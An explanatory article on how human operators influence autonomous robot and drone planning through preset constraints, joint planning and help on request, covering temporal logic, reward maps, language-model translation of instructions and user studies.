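# How operators guide robot planning: constraints set in advance, mixed-initiative planning and on-demand intervention

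## When can a person influence what an autonomous robot plans to do?

An autonomous robot chooses its own actions at least part of the time, using what it senses and a model of the world. It makes these choices with a planner, which is software that searches for a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that reaches a goal. People usually stay involved. An operator, the person who directs or supervises one or more robots, usually knows things that the model leaves out and can add that knowledge to a plan in three main ways. With prior constraints, the operator gives the system limits and preferences before it chooses a goal or makes a plan. In mixed-initiative planning, the operator and the software build the plan together, and both propose, change and reject parts of it. With on-demand intervention, the robot works alone and takes human input only when it requests help.

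### A search near an airport

Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, give an example of what a planner can miss. A team of drones is searching for missing hikers near a small airport, where parts of the airspace may be closed to drones. The planner's model cannot represent no-fly zones, so the planner could not tell a legal route from an illegal one even with more computing time.

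A *state* is the situation at one moment, as far as the model represents it. Here it includes where each drone is, how much battery it has left, and which parts of the map the team has covered. An *action*, such as flying to the next map cell or taking a photograph, changes the state. A *goal* is a condition the operator or the system is working to bring about, in this case that the drones find the hikers. A *plan* is a course of action that should lead from the present state to the goal.

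Singh and colleagues write this down as a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when actions have uncertain results. It has five parts:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- a function P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less

The planner produces a policy π, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The goal is often to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t. A policy can handle unexpected events if the model includes them. For example, if the model includes the chance that wind pushes a drone into a neighbouring cell, the policy already specifies an action for that cell.

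The planner's model does not include the airport. Singh and colleagues represent this gap with two models. The planner uses a base model, while an augmented model, with its own transitions and rewards, describes the environment in which the drones fly. The best policy on the base model can therefore send a drone across a runway approach. The operator knows part of both models, including where the closed airspace lies.

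A *constraint* limits which plans are acceptable. The planner cannot represent an airport, but it can represent positions, so the operator can forbid the drones to enter certain cells. This no-fly rule is a hard constraint, which every acceptable plan must meet. A preference for searching the valley before the ridge could be a soft constraint, which a plan may break for a stated penalty. Operators can express such conditions in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for conditions over time, or as a map of rewards for visiting different places. Singh and colleagues let the operator change the planner's starting state and objective, but not its model of how actions work. They expected rewriting action definitions under time pressure to be difficult and error-prone.

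If the operator adds the forbidden cells while the drones are in the air, the old plan may no longer be acceptable. If so, the system has to make a new one. This is called *replanning*, and a change in the world or the goal can also require it. *PEACE* (2026) describes replanning in a drone whose planner is a large language model. A separate safety layer checks every motion command against a permitted altitude range and a boundary around the takeoff point. It adjusts an altitude that is out of range. If a command would cross the boundary, the layer aborts it and returns a structured failure message for replanning. The software then rebuilds the planner's input from a fresh snapshot of the world, so that the new plan is not based on conditions at launch.

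### Where the three arrangements fit

Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution. Operators set prior constraints before goal setting or planning. Mixed-initiative planning happens mainly while the plan is being made, although the operator and the software may also set the goal together. On-demand intervention happens mostly during execution, when a drone meets something its plan did not provide for, but a robot can also ask earlier, for instance whether it may adopt a new goal.

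The sequence is a loop, because each round of replanning returns the system to the planning stage. "Prior" therefore means before a given plan, which can be long after takeoff. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, instead distinguish human involvement before the robot starts running from involvement while it runs. By their definition, an operator who specifies the closed cells mid-search is involved at runtime, but the cells are still a prior constraint because the next plan has to respect them. Constraints are often added late in this kind of work. Parashar, Sanneman and colleagues (2020), in *A Taxonomy for Characterizing Modes of Interactions in Goal-driven, Human-robot Teams*, describe urban search and rescue as a setting where new constraints appear during the mission and the team may have to redefine its tasks as information comes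 in. Operators in that setting need to be able to set limits after launch as well as before it.

So far the goal has come from a person. Some systems also have goal reasoning, the ability to form, rank and drop their own goals while they operate. In an *AI Magazine* article, David Aha defines the field as the study of agents that can deliberate on and select their own objectives. In one common design, the software compares what it observes with what it expected from the plan. When the two differ, it generates possible explanations, proposes goals suited to those explanations, and selects which goals to pass to the planner.

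Suppose a drone searching along a ridge spots a red hat beside a stream, much like an example in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025). A drone with a fixed goal reports the hat and continues along the ridge, while a drone with goal reasoning may adopt a new goal and search downstream instead. An operator who reviews only plans gets involved after the drone has chosen its goal. To influence that choice beforehand, the operator can rule out certain kinds of goal or rank the kinds that are allowed. The operator can also require approval for each new goal, but this needs a working radio link. An underwater vehicle that can communicate only at the surface must often choose goals using only the limits and rankings it was given before diving.

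*Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences* argues that a separate goal-reasoning module should determine such rankings before planning starts when priorities change or come from outside the agent. The paper also argues that always choosing goals first, or always making plans first, is too simple when the two trade off against each other. For example, searching downstream may look attractive until the planner calculates that it would use most of the remaining battery power. The operator's ranking may then need to be reconsidered, so goal choice and planning overlap.

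### Timing, initiative and authority

The timing of a person's input does not determine who starts the exchange (initiative) or whose choice stands if the operator and the system disagree (authority). The arrangements typically differ in all three.

| Arrangement | Timing | Initiative | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior constraint | Before the system chooses a goal or makes a plan | Operator | Operator, for a hard constraint; the planner may override a soft one at its stated cost |
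| Mixed-initiative planning | While the plan takes shape | Operator or software | Depends on the design |
| On-demand intervention | When the robot asks, mostly during execution | Robot | Usually the operator, if an answer comes |

A robot can take the initiative while a human keeps the final say. Jiang and Arkin survey a remote-control system by Bruemmer and colleagues, who proposed that the robot could announce that it is taking over a task and let the human veto the move. In an architecture by Adams and colleagues, either side can intervene in goals, plans or execution, and the human normally prevails in a conflict. As an exception, the robot can abort the mission if its sensors detect signs of panic in the operator.

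Systems also differ in how much the robot does by itself and who may change that. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) treat a robot's level of autonomy as the set of tasks it takes on or receives. In their terms, only the operator can change the level under adjustable autonomy, only the robot can under adaptive autonomy, and both can under mixed initiative. An operator who tells a drone to stop picking its own search areas and wait for assignments is using adjustable autonomy. If the drone makes that switch by itself after losing track of its position, the autonomy is adaptive.

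Researchers use the term "adjustable autonomy" differently. Kim and colleagues cite a definition in which the robot chooses to lower its own level of autonomy and pass decisions to someone else, which Hardin and Goodrich would call adaptive. Kim and colleagues also cite work on robots that include asking for help among their possible actions. In a Markov decision process, such a robot's policy assigns "ask the operator" to some states and actions like "fly north" to others. Asking takes up the operator's attention, so it affects both neglect time (how long a robot can work acceptably without a person) and fan-out (the number of robots one person can manage).

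### From supervisory control to mixed initiative

The subject began with the problem of controlling machines at a distance. An operator on Earth who steers a mechanical arm on the Moon sees each movement only after a delay, so continuous steering by hand works badly. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, proposed a computer-controlled remote unit that makes limited decisions under supervision from home base. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, later described an exchange in which the operator sends information including goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and the machine reports what it has done and where it has run into difficulty. This exchange already includes limits set in advance and a channel through which a robot could ask for help. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*,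 reviewed the same kind of supervision for semiautonomous underwater systems. *Telerobotics*, a 2016 handbook chapter, still places supervisory control at one end of a spectrum, with direct manual control at the other.

Jiang and Arkin trace the term "mixed initiative" to Carbonell, who used it in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and they date its arrival in human-robot teams to 1997. That year, in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues considered a robot that does most of a job alone while a person takes over the difficult parts and then hands control back. They worried that the robot's model might no longer match the world after the handback, for example because the person had left a fastener loose or put a tool down at an unexpected angle. They proposed that the robot keep monitoring the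 task while the human works, replan to account for what the human did, and stop to ask for help in abnormal situations even where the plan called for none. Much of this was still a proposal, since they had not yet applied the planning layer of their software to such tasks, and they conceded that the machine is rarely on an equal footing with the human.

In 2015 Jiang and Arkin tightened the definition of mixed initiative. They defined an initiative as an element of the mission, anything from steering the robot to setting its goals, and counted it as mixed only if the human and the robot could each seize control of it from the other. Their taxonomy classifies systems by which of the three mission phases the human and the robot share, how the robot judges when to step in, and how the two coordinate the handover. Many systems that their designers had called mixed-initiative did not meet the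 definition. One was MAPGEN, the planning tool that ground staff used for the Mars Exploration Rovers, in which the user triggers every planning operation. The definition is strict, since it excludes MAPGEN even though a person and a planner work on the same plan. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) still relies on it.

### Systems that combine the arrangements

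Most designers can combine these arrangements. In the red-hat example, *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* uses a ten-stage process built around a language model. The software assesses how relevant the hat is and what it implies for the search, then drafts a plan. It checks the plan for ethical, safety and regulatory concerns, which is where a no-fly rule would naturally fit, and determines whether the drones can act alone. If they cannot, it asks the operator through a purpose-built screen and waits. The operator can reject the clue or refine the tasks before the mission planner assigns them to drones. A single clue may therefore involve preset checks, a request for help and joint planning, although the operator takes part only if the software asks.

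*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) combines prior constraints and on-demand intervention more closely. Its software checks each proposed search against a model of where the missing person could plausibly be, given the time elapsed and barriers such as rivers and cliffs, then approves the plan, refers it to a human or rejects it. Preset limits also keep the drones from starting an expensive or implausible search without oversight, so whoever sets those limits decides before takeoff which plans an operator will see.

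Researchers have not settled how far such limits should move during a mission. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, lists how authority should shift between a supervisor and a robot team as an open question, and suggests that designers base the conditions for intervention on safety, feasibility and progress. In the hiker search, that might mean calling the operator when a route comes close to the runway, when the remaining batteries are not enough to cover the assigned area, or when an hour of flying has produced no sign of the hiker.

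## How does a planner follow constraints set in advance?

A constraint set in advance has an effect only if it changes something the planner computes. It can change which goals the planner works on, which plans it accepts, or how it scores plans. Operators can set these constraints by stating preferences about goals, writing rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), or raising and lowering the value of places on a map.

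Tate's *Multi-agent Planning via Mutually Constraining the Space of Behaviour* treats a plan as a set of constraints on behaviour. Some constraints put an activity into the plan, and others restrict the order of activities, the resources they use or where they happen. Each constraint that a person or the software adds leaves fewer acceptable ways to act. Tate also proposed limits on the planner's authority. A person would authorise O-Plan, planning software from the University of Edinburgh, to plan one phase of a mission to a chosen level of detail. The software would then stop until the person allowed it to add more detail, and it would need separate permission to carry out each phase.

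### Hard and soft constraints

Suppose a drone in the hiker search has two routes to its next search area. The direct route takes 6 moves and crosses one forbidden cell near the runway. A detour takes 8 moves and avoids that cell. Each move adds 1 to a route's score, and the planner chooses the acceptable route with the lowest score.

If the rule about that cell is a soft constraint, the planner adds the penalty to the cost of the direct route.

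| Rule about the forbidden cell | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 8 | Direct route |
| Hard constraint | Not acceptable | 8 | Detour |
| Soft constraint, penalty 1 | 7 | 8 | Direct route, breaking the rule |
| Soft constraint, penalty 5 | 11 | 8 | Detour |

Crossing the cell saves 2 moves, so the planner is sure to obey the soft constraint only if the penalty is more than 2. A penalty of 1 does not change the route, even though the operator who set it may think of it as a rule.

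The right penalty also depends on the drone's alternatives. If the short detour becomes unavailable and the next one takes 14 moves, a penalty of 5 no longer keeps the drone away from the runway, because crossing totals only 11. A hard constraint would still keep it away. But if there were no detour at all, the planner would find no acceptable plan under the hard constraint, while under the soft one it could still send the drone across the runway.

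So far, every move has had a certain result. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the model introduced earlier for planning with uncertain results, the planner weighs penalties by their probability. A third route might take 6 moves and run beside the forbidden cell, with a 10% chance that wind pushes the drone into it. With a penalty of 5, the expected total of moves and penalties is 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5. The planner chooses this route over the detour, even though one flight in ten will break the rule. Singh and colleagues define a policy as valid only if the trajectories it produces satisfy the constraint, which rules out the third route. Under this definition, there may be no valid policy where wind could push a drone into closed airspace from almost anywhere.

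### Preferences about goals

An agent with goal reasoning needs guidance before it has a goal to plan for. *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent* (Floyd, Roberts and Aha) describes an agent that works for one supervisor. The supervisor gives it an order and some preferences at the start of a mission, and the two have no contact until the mission ends. The agent therefore has to judge by itself whether an unexpected event calls for a new goal.

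The supervisor's preferences are weights between 0 and 1 on four factors: time, the agent's safety, gathering information and helping people in distress. The designers rate each type of goal's expected effect on each factor as +1 (benefit), −1 (harm) or 0 (no effect).

| Possible new goal | Time | Agent safety | Information | Helping people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispose of a dangerous device | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
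| Talk to someone who may know something | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Investigate a suspicious location | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Take a detour around a damaged path | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent estimates the utility of a goal by multiplying each effect f by the weight p that the supervisor gave and by a constant C, then adding up the results:

utility = C₁f₁p₁ + C₂f₂p₂ + … + Cₙfₙpₙ

Supervisors rarely state all their preferences. They may mention only those that seem relevant, give vague ones such as "drive slowly", or fail to consider a factor at all. The agent can ignore a missing weight or replace it with a fixed value. Suppose every constant is 1 and a supervisor gives only two weights, 0.5 for time and 0.9 for information. If the agent ignores the missing weights, a conversation is worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 and a detour around a damaged path is worth −0.5, so the agent will rule out the detour.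 If the supervisor had also given safety a weight of 0.8, the detour would have been worth −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. Floyd and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who omits safety because injury seems unlikely. Under this formula, that omission makes the agent less willing to protect itself when something does go wrong.

Goals can also be hard or soft. The agent treats the supervisor's orders as hard goals unless the supervisor marks them as optional, and it treats the goals it generates itself as soft. When a new goal appears, the agent determines whether it is hard or soft and then estimates its utility. It discards a soft goal whose utility is zero or less. It adds any other goal to the current set and replans for the whole set.

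For this step the agent uses partial satisfaction planning, which looks for the plan with the highest net benefit, meaning the total utility of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. A valid plan must achieve every hard goal but can leave out soft ones. For example, the agent may include a conversation with a utility of 0.4 if the person is standing beside the route, but skip it if reaching them takes many moves.

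Floyd and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated grid world with obstacles and eight random events per mission. In each trial the simulated supervisor had random weights and revealed up to four of them, rounded to low, medium or high. The score was the total true utility of the soft goals the agent achieved, minus a penalty for each action and another for failing to carry out the original order. Averaged over 25 experiments of 1,000 trials each, the agent scored 30,693. A version that first picked the high-utility goals and then planned for all of them scored 4,136. Accepting every new goal as a hard goal gave 2,375, because sometimes no plan could achieve them all, and following only the original order gave −3,442.

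The large gap between the first two scores supports the view that an agent should consider the resources a plan would use while it chooses its goals. The version that chose goals separately was too cautious and passed up opportunities that would have used few resources. The test is weaker evidence about human supervisors, because the simulated supervisors' preferences fitted the agent's formula exactly.

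### Rules over time

Utilities help an agent choose among goals, but they are a poor way to express a rule about the order of events. LTL is designed for such rules. Its formulas are built from *atomic propositions*, basic statements that are either true or false in each state, such as "the drone is in the no-fly zone". A formula is then true or false of a whole sequence of states. The main operators are:

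- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step
- p U q ("until"): q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it

Operators can combine these with the logical symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then). For example, "Never enter the no-fly zone" becomes G ¬nofly.

"Photograph A before B" is harder. Let photoA be true at the moment when the drone photographs A, and photoB likewise. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, translate "eventually one thing, and after that eventually another" in a way that would give F(photoA ∧ F photoB). This formula guarantees a photograph of A followed by one of B. It also accepts a drone that photographs B, then A, then B again. If the operator wants no photograph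 of B until the drone has one of A, the formula should be ¬photoB U photoA. This version in turn does not require the drone to photograph B at all, so the full instruction needs a third part:

G ¬nofly ∧ (¬photoB U photoA) ∧ F photoB

Singh and colleagues distinguish safety constraints, under which something bad never happens, from liveness constraints, under which something good eventually happens. A drone breaks the safety constraint G ¬nofly as soon as it enters the no-fly zone, but it can't break the liveness constraint F photoB while it is still flying, because it could always take the photograph later. Operators who need something done on time therefore have to add a deadline. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated mine rover by adding a proposition that becomes true when time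 runs out. After the rover places an explosive charge, the rule G(explosive → (¬deadline_60 U ¬blast_zone)) requires it to leave the blast zone before 60 seconds have passed. Rules can also cover events that may never happen. For example, G(gas → F(exit ∧ report)) requires the rover to go to the exit and make a report whenever it detects gas.

An ordinary planner cannot use these formulas directly because it assigns an action to each state, and the state may not record what has already happened. For example, a drone halfway between A and B should fly to A if it has photographed nothing and to B if it has already photographed A, but its position is the same in both cases.

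In the usual solution, described by Singh and colleagues, software first turns the formula into a *finite-state machine*, which tracks how much of the rule the drone has satisfied. The machine for the photography instruction needs four states. In the table below, the first column gives the current state, and the other columns give the state that follows each event. If nothing relevant happens, the machine stays in the same state.

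| Machine's present state | Drone photographs A | Drone photographs B | Drone enters no-fly zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither photographed | A done | Violated | Violated |
| A done | A done | Both done | Violated |
| Both done | Both done | Both done | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The software then combines the machine with the original planning problem. Each new state is a pair (s, q), where s describes the world and q is the state of the machine. When an action takes the world from s to s′, the machine moves from q to q′, the state the table gives for what happened in s′. The probability of reaching the pair (s′, q′) is the original P(s, a, s′), and the probability of reaching s′ with any other machine state is 0. The combined problem is an ordinary planning problem, so the planner can search for a route to any pair in which the machine's state is "Both done"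 without having to process LTL.

If the original problem has 100 states, the combined one has up to 400. Longer instructions can make it much larger. If the drone must visit ten places in any order, the machine needs a separate state for each possible set of places already visited. That is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machine states, so the combined problem has up to 102,400 states.

A hard constraint can offset some of this growth, because the planner can discard every pair whose machine state is "Violated", along with everything that follows from it. With a soft constraint, the planner has to keep those pairs, because breaking the rule might still lead to the best plan. Singh and colleagues give this as one reason why average planning time rose from 0.57 to 55.2 seconds when they added people's preferences as soft constraints, although they attribute the longest delays to a limitation of their particular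 planner. Preferences can also direct a search, and in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-Level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah encoded people's strategies as soft preferences partly to reduce planning time.

When the planner finds a plan under a hard constraint, the plan satisfies the formula by construction. This guarantee covers only what the formula states, and it holds only within the planner's model. If the model has the no-fly zone in the wrong place, a plan can satisfy G ¬nofly and still send the drone across the runway approach.

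### Values on a map

Many preferences are simply about places, and an operator can express these without writing a formula. A reward map gives each place a number, which the planner adds to its score when the robot goes there. In the terms of an MDP, the operator changes the reward and leaves the states, actions and probabilities alone. If h(c) is the operator's value for cell c, the planner replaces the original reward with

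R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + h(cell of s′)

A value of −5 on the runway cell has the same effect as the soft constraint with a penalty of 5. A positive value attracts the drone.

The planner then calculates how good each state is, counting everything that could follow from it. This value, V(s), satisfies the equation

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) [R′(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum covers all possible next states and the planner picks the action a with the highest total. Through V, a number that the operator places on one cell affects decisions many moves away, but the discount factor γ weakens it with distance. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for about 6.6 if the drone collects it on its fifth move and only about 1.4 on its twentieth. An operator who marks a distant valley as important may see the drone ignore it in favour of modest rewards nearby.

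Positive values can also keep the drone in one place. Suppose the drone receives a reward of 3 for every step it spends in a cell, and every step carries a penalty of 1. Hovering there gains it 2 per step, for a discounted total of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 over an endless mission, so it will not leave to collect a single reward of 10 elsewhere. Designers can prevent this by giving the reward only on the first visit. The state then has to record which places the drone has visited, much as the finite-state machine records which photographs the drone has taken.

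Kelley and Ouimet's naval planning system uses a heat map of rewards. Singh and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Kelley, Ouimet and others on an interface that lets the operator raise or lower the agent's rewards, for example to attract it to a useful area. The operator can change the map whenever there is time, and the planner can keep using the latest version without waiting for an answer, so the design avoids both tight joint planning and explicit requests for help. The 2017 paper reported no controlled experiments with people, and a 2018 paper on the system had no human results yet. Neither paper includes a test of whether operators choose values that lead to better plans, so the case for the system rests on its design.

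Setting values cell by cell would also be slow on a large map. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed use software to infer the operator's reward map from a small amount of input in several forms. This saves work, but the software has to estimate values for places the operator never mentioned.

This kind of reward map cannot express "photograph A before B", because its values don't change with what the drone has already done. Singh and colleagues regard reward maps as a complement to LTL, suited to simple constraints. They expect LTL to work better for large teams of robots because it is closer to how people describe behaviour. A designer can use both, with an LTL formula to keep the drones out of closed airspace and a reward map to rank the places they may search.

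### From ordinary language to a formal rule

Most operators cannot write LTL, so researchers have built software that translates ordinary instructions into it. The software has to identify the places, objects and events the words refer to, and then how these relate in time. In an example from Schön and colleagues, "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" becomes F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2.

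Large language models now translate instructions into logical formulas well, though not perfectly. Schön and colleagues tested translators on three sets of instructions. They counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended one, so that both held for exactly the same sequences of states. The first set had 678 instructions for a robot that visits numbered places, carries objects and takes photographs. The second had 1,992 sentences with rule structures that did not appear in the training data, and the third had 599 commands for the mine rover.

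| Translator | Places and objects | Unfamiliar rule structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Question-based translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model with extra training | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Best result from 20 small models without extra training | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |

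Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra run in remote data centres, which a rover underground may be unable to reach. Schön and colleagues designed the question-based translator for this situation, and it runs on the robot. It answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, then fills in standard formulas. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, it took about a second per instruction for the rover and for the robot with places and objects. It took about 7.5 seconds for the unfamiliar structures, where it had to build the formula level by level.

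Even the best of these translators, with 97.2% accuracy, will get at least one command wrong in about a quarter of missions with ten commands, if errors are independent.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how closely the commands resemble the training examples. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, trained small, older language models that could produce only grammatical formulas. With 2,000 training examples, accuracy was above 99% on each of three collections of commands. When they trained on two collections and tested on the third, accuracy fell to between 21.2% and 63.2%, depending on the collection left out. A high score on one robot's commands is therefore weak evidence that the translator will do well on another's.

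A grammatical formula can also have the wrong meaning. In *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), one compact model working from a prompt alone wrote grammatical formulas 95.7% of the time but correct ones only 68.5%.

Some translation errors come from misreading what words refer to. In "Follow if it leaves there", an example from English and colleagues, the translator has to connect "it" and "there" to an object and a street in the previous sentence. *TESS* (2026) reports a simpler error in a planning system whose translation module was 96.0% accurate. Given an instruction to go to a dishwasher and "close it", the module produced a goal of being close to the dishwasher. The result conflicted with the rest of the task, so the planner found no plan.

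Other mistakes concern time. In an example from English and colleagues, a language model dropped the word "eventually" when it rewrote a sentence for translation. The prompt in *NL2RCtrl* (2026) addresses two more. It states that "a until b" requires b to happen at some point, and it instructs the model not to add "always" to a requirement that does not call for it. With an unneeded "always", an instruction to go to the blue region could become G blue, which a robot cannot satisfy unless it starts in the blue region.

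The dishwasher error left the planner without a plan, so the operator could tell that something was wrong. If a formula is too permissive, the planner can still produce a plan, and the operator gets no such warning. Using F(photoA ∧ F photoB) to forbid early photographs of B would be such an error. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), which tested goals written in a standard planning language, found subtle false positives among mostly correct results.

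A planner will satisfy a formula even if it is wrong, so people need to catch these errors before planning starts. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot system that lets people review the translated constraints at that point and correct the interpretation. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 software requirements five times each. To help readers who do not know LTL, they had each model explain which words in the requirement led to which part of the formula, and they suggest drawing formulas as timelines. They also describe nl2spec, an earlier tool that translates phrases separately so that a user can correct one without rewriting the rest. A model's explanation can sound right even when the formula is wrong. An example of a plan that the formula permits may be easier to judge,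 because an operator who sees a drone photograph B, then A, then B again can recognise the mistake without reading the formula.

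## Can operators write constraints that improve a plan?

People with little training in planning can write constraints that improve a plan, at least when researchers translate their words into logic for them. They find it much harder to judge everything that a set of constraints permits, so a constraint that improves the current plan may still allow a bad plan when the system replans.

### Six drone surveillance missions

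Singh and colleagues asked 24 people, some of them from defence science and government, each to act as the operator of a drone team. Over half of the 24 had a qualification in computer science. The drones had to photograph every target (an unidentified vessel), visit each of a set of assets at least once and, in some missions, deliver pallets.

In each of six missions, participants saw a map with a plan that the software had made. They also received an "intelligence update" with facts missing from the planner's model. One update reported fog in two cells of the map, where photographs would probably fail. The model could not represent fog, so participants had to describe the problem in terms of drones, cells and photographs.

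Participants first wrote a better plan of their own. They then wrote, in ordinary language, the goals and preferences they would give the planner to get that plan. The researchers encoded these by hand as soft constraints in LTL, and the planner made a new plan from each person's constraints.

The researchers scored the plans with a second model that included the new facts. A plan earned 20 points for each goal or preference it achieved and 10 for each required ordering it kept, and lost 1 point for each action. If the update gave no probability for an uncertain event, the researchers assumed 50%. A plan's expected return is its average score over all the ways the mission could turn out. The last column of the table shows the improvement over the original plan as a share of the largest possible improvement.

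| New information | Original plan | Average plan with constraints | Best possible plan | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog covers part of the area | 72 | 80.9 | 83 | 81% |
| One target is friendly; another is hostile and has missiles | 65 | 70.7 | 87 | 26% |
| A headwind will delay one drone | 76 | 85.8 | 92 | 61% |
| One drone is out of service; one target is friendly | 63 | 67.3 | 68 | 86% |
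| Two drones are low on fuel and may not reach their targets | 53 | 58.7 | 70 | 34% |
| The location of a resource for delivery is uncertain | 70 | 76.9 | 80 | 69% |

The constraints raised the expected return by 10.2% on average, and the gain was statistically significant in every mission. Of the 144 responses, 9 failed to improve the plan, and one of those made it worse because the participant had misunderstood the update.

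The original plans were easy to beat, however, since the planner had made them without the new information. The share of the possible gain is a harder test, and results on it varied widely. Participants did well when the update mainly ruled something out, as with the fog or the broken drone, but much less well with the missiles and the low fuel, where they had to weigh risk against reward. Nobody had told them how the scoring worked, so some of the shortfall may come from the points the researchers chose rather than from poor judgement.

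The procedure was also slow for a mission in progress. Participants had no time limit and typically took 30 to 40 minutes to complete the study. The researchers needed another 30 minutes on average to encode six responses, or about 5 minutes each. In the headwind mission, the planner then took more than 5 minutes on average to find a plan, though its speed depended heavily on the request. It needed 1.1 seconds when one participant assigned a different target to each drone, but 185 seconds when another wanted a single drone to photograph both targets.

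### Declarative and control constraints

A *control constraint* describes how a robot should act, for example that a particular drone should go to a cell, take a photograph and then go to an asset. A *declarative constraint* describes something that should be true of the plan, such as that this drone photographs this target, and leaves the planner to work out how. Singh and colleagues classified 32 of the 144 responses as control and 112 as declarative. Participants used more declarative constraints in later missions, perhaps because they had gained experience or because those missions were more complex.

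Declarative constraints can improve a plan because they leave some choices to the planner. In the fog mission, many participants' own plans sent a drone to photograph the target from a cell three moves away from the next asset. Most of these participants wrote constraints that only ruled out photographs in certain cells, and the planner found a cell one move from the asset. The planner's versions scored 1.2 points more on average than the participants' own plans.

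The same freedom can make a plan worse. In the missile mission, the planner's versions scored 3.1 points lower than the participants' own plans, because the constraints did not direct the drones as participants had intended. Participants never saw the plans that their constraints produced. Singh and colleagues believe that seeing those plans would have let participants correct the constraints.

Many plans can satisfy a declarative constraint, so the planner is likely to produce one the operator does not expect. Suppose an operator pictures a drone photographing a ship and then flying on to the harbour, but writes only "Drone 1 should photograph the ship." The planner may send the drone to the harbour first, or have it approach the ship from a side the operator did not expect. Both plans meet the constraint, and the planner chooses between them using its objective function, which does not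 account for what the operator had in mind.

Singh and colleagues conclude that declarative constraints produced plans further from participants' expectations, and they warn that such surprises could reduce trust. Their evidence is indirect. They counted the actions in each participant's own plan that were missing from the planner's version, and found no significant overall difference between the two types of constraint. They did find a difference between missions, with an average of 5.5 missing actions in the first three and 6.5 in the last three, when declarative constraints were more common. But the later missions also posed different problems, so the type of constraint may not be the cause.

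Encoding a control constraint can also lose some of its meaning. One participant wrote that a drone should move to cell (4,3) and take a picture of a target. The researchers encoded this with an operator called "sometime-after", which in LTL gives G(at_4_3 → F photo). Taken by itself, this formula only requires a photograph at some point after any visit to the cell, so the drone could take the photograph somewhere else or never visit the cell.

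### Strategies for solving a hard problem

In the surveillance study, people supplied facts that the planner lacked. People can also help a planner that has all the facts but cannot search every possible plan. In *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-Level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah tested this with 36 people, mostly students. Each person worked on two standard planning problems, one about flying passengers between cities and one about pointing satellites at objects in space. Each person saw only one of three versions of the problems: a simple one, one with numerical quantities such as fuel, or one in which actions take time and can overlap.

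Participants had 30 minutes per problem to devise a strategy, such as "Try to fly using plane1 as much as possible," and write a plan. Two experimenters encoded the strategies as soft preferences, and the planner had 30 minutes to find its best plan with each one. Lower costs in the table are better.

| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with people's strategies | People's own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
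| Flights, simple | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Flights, numerical | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
| Flights, timed | 806 | 707 | 656 |
| Satellites, simple | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, numerical | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
| Satellites, timed | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

The strategies lowered the average cost in five of the six cases, and the reduction was statistically significant in the four numerical and timed ones. The exception was the simple satellite problem, where the planner had already found a plan with the lowest possible cost, so the strategies could not improve it. Kim, Banks and Shah report an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the mean of the four significant cases. The mean of all six is about 8%.

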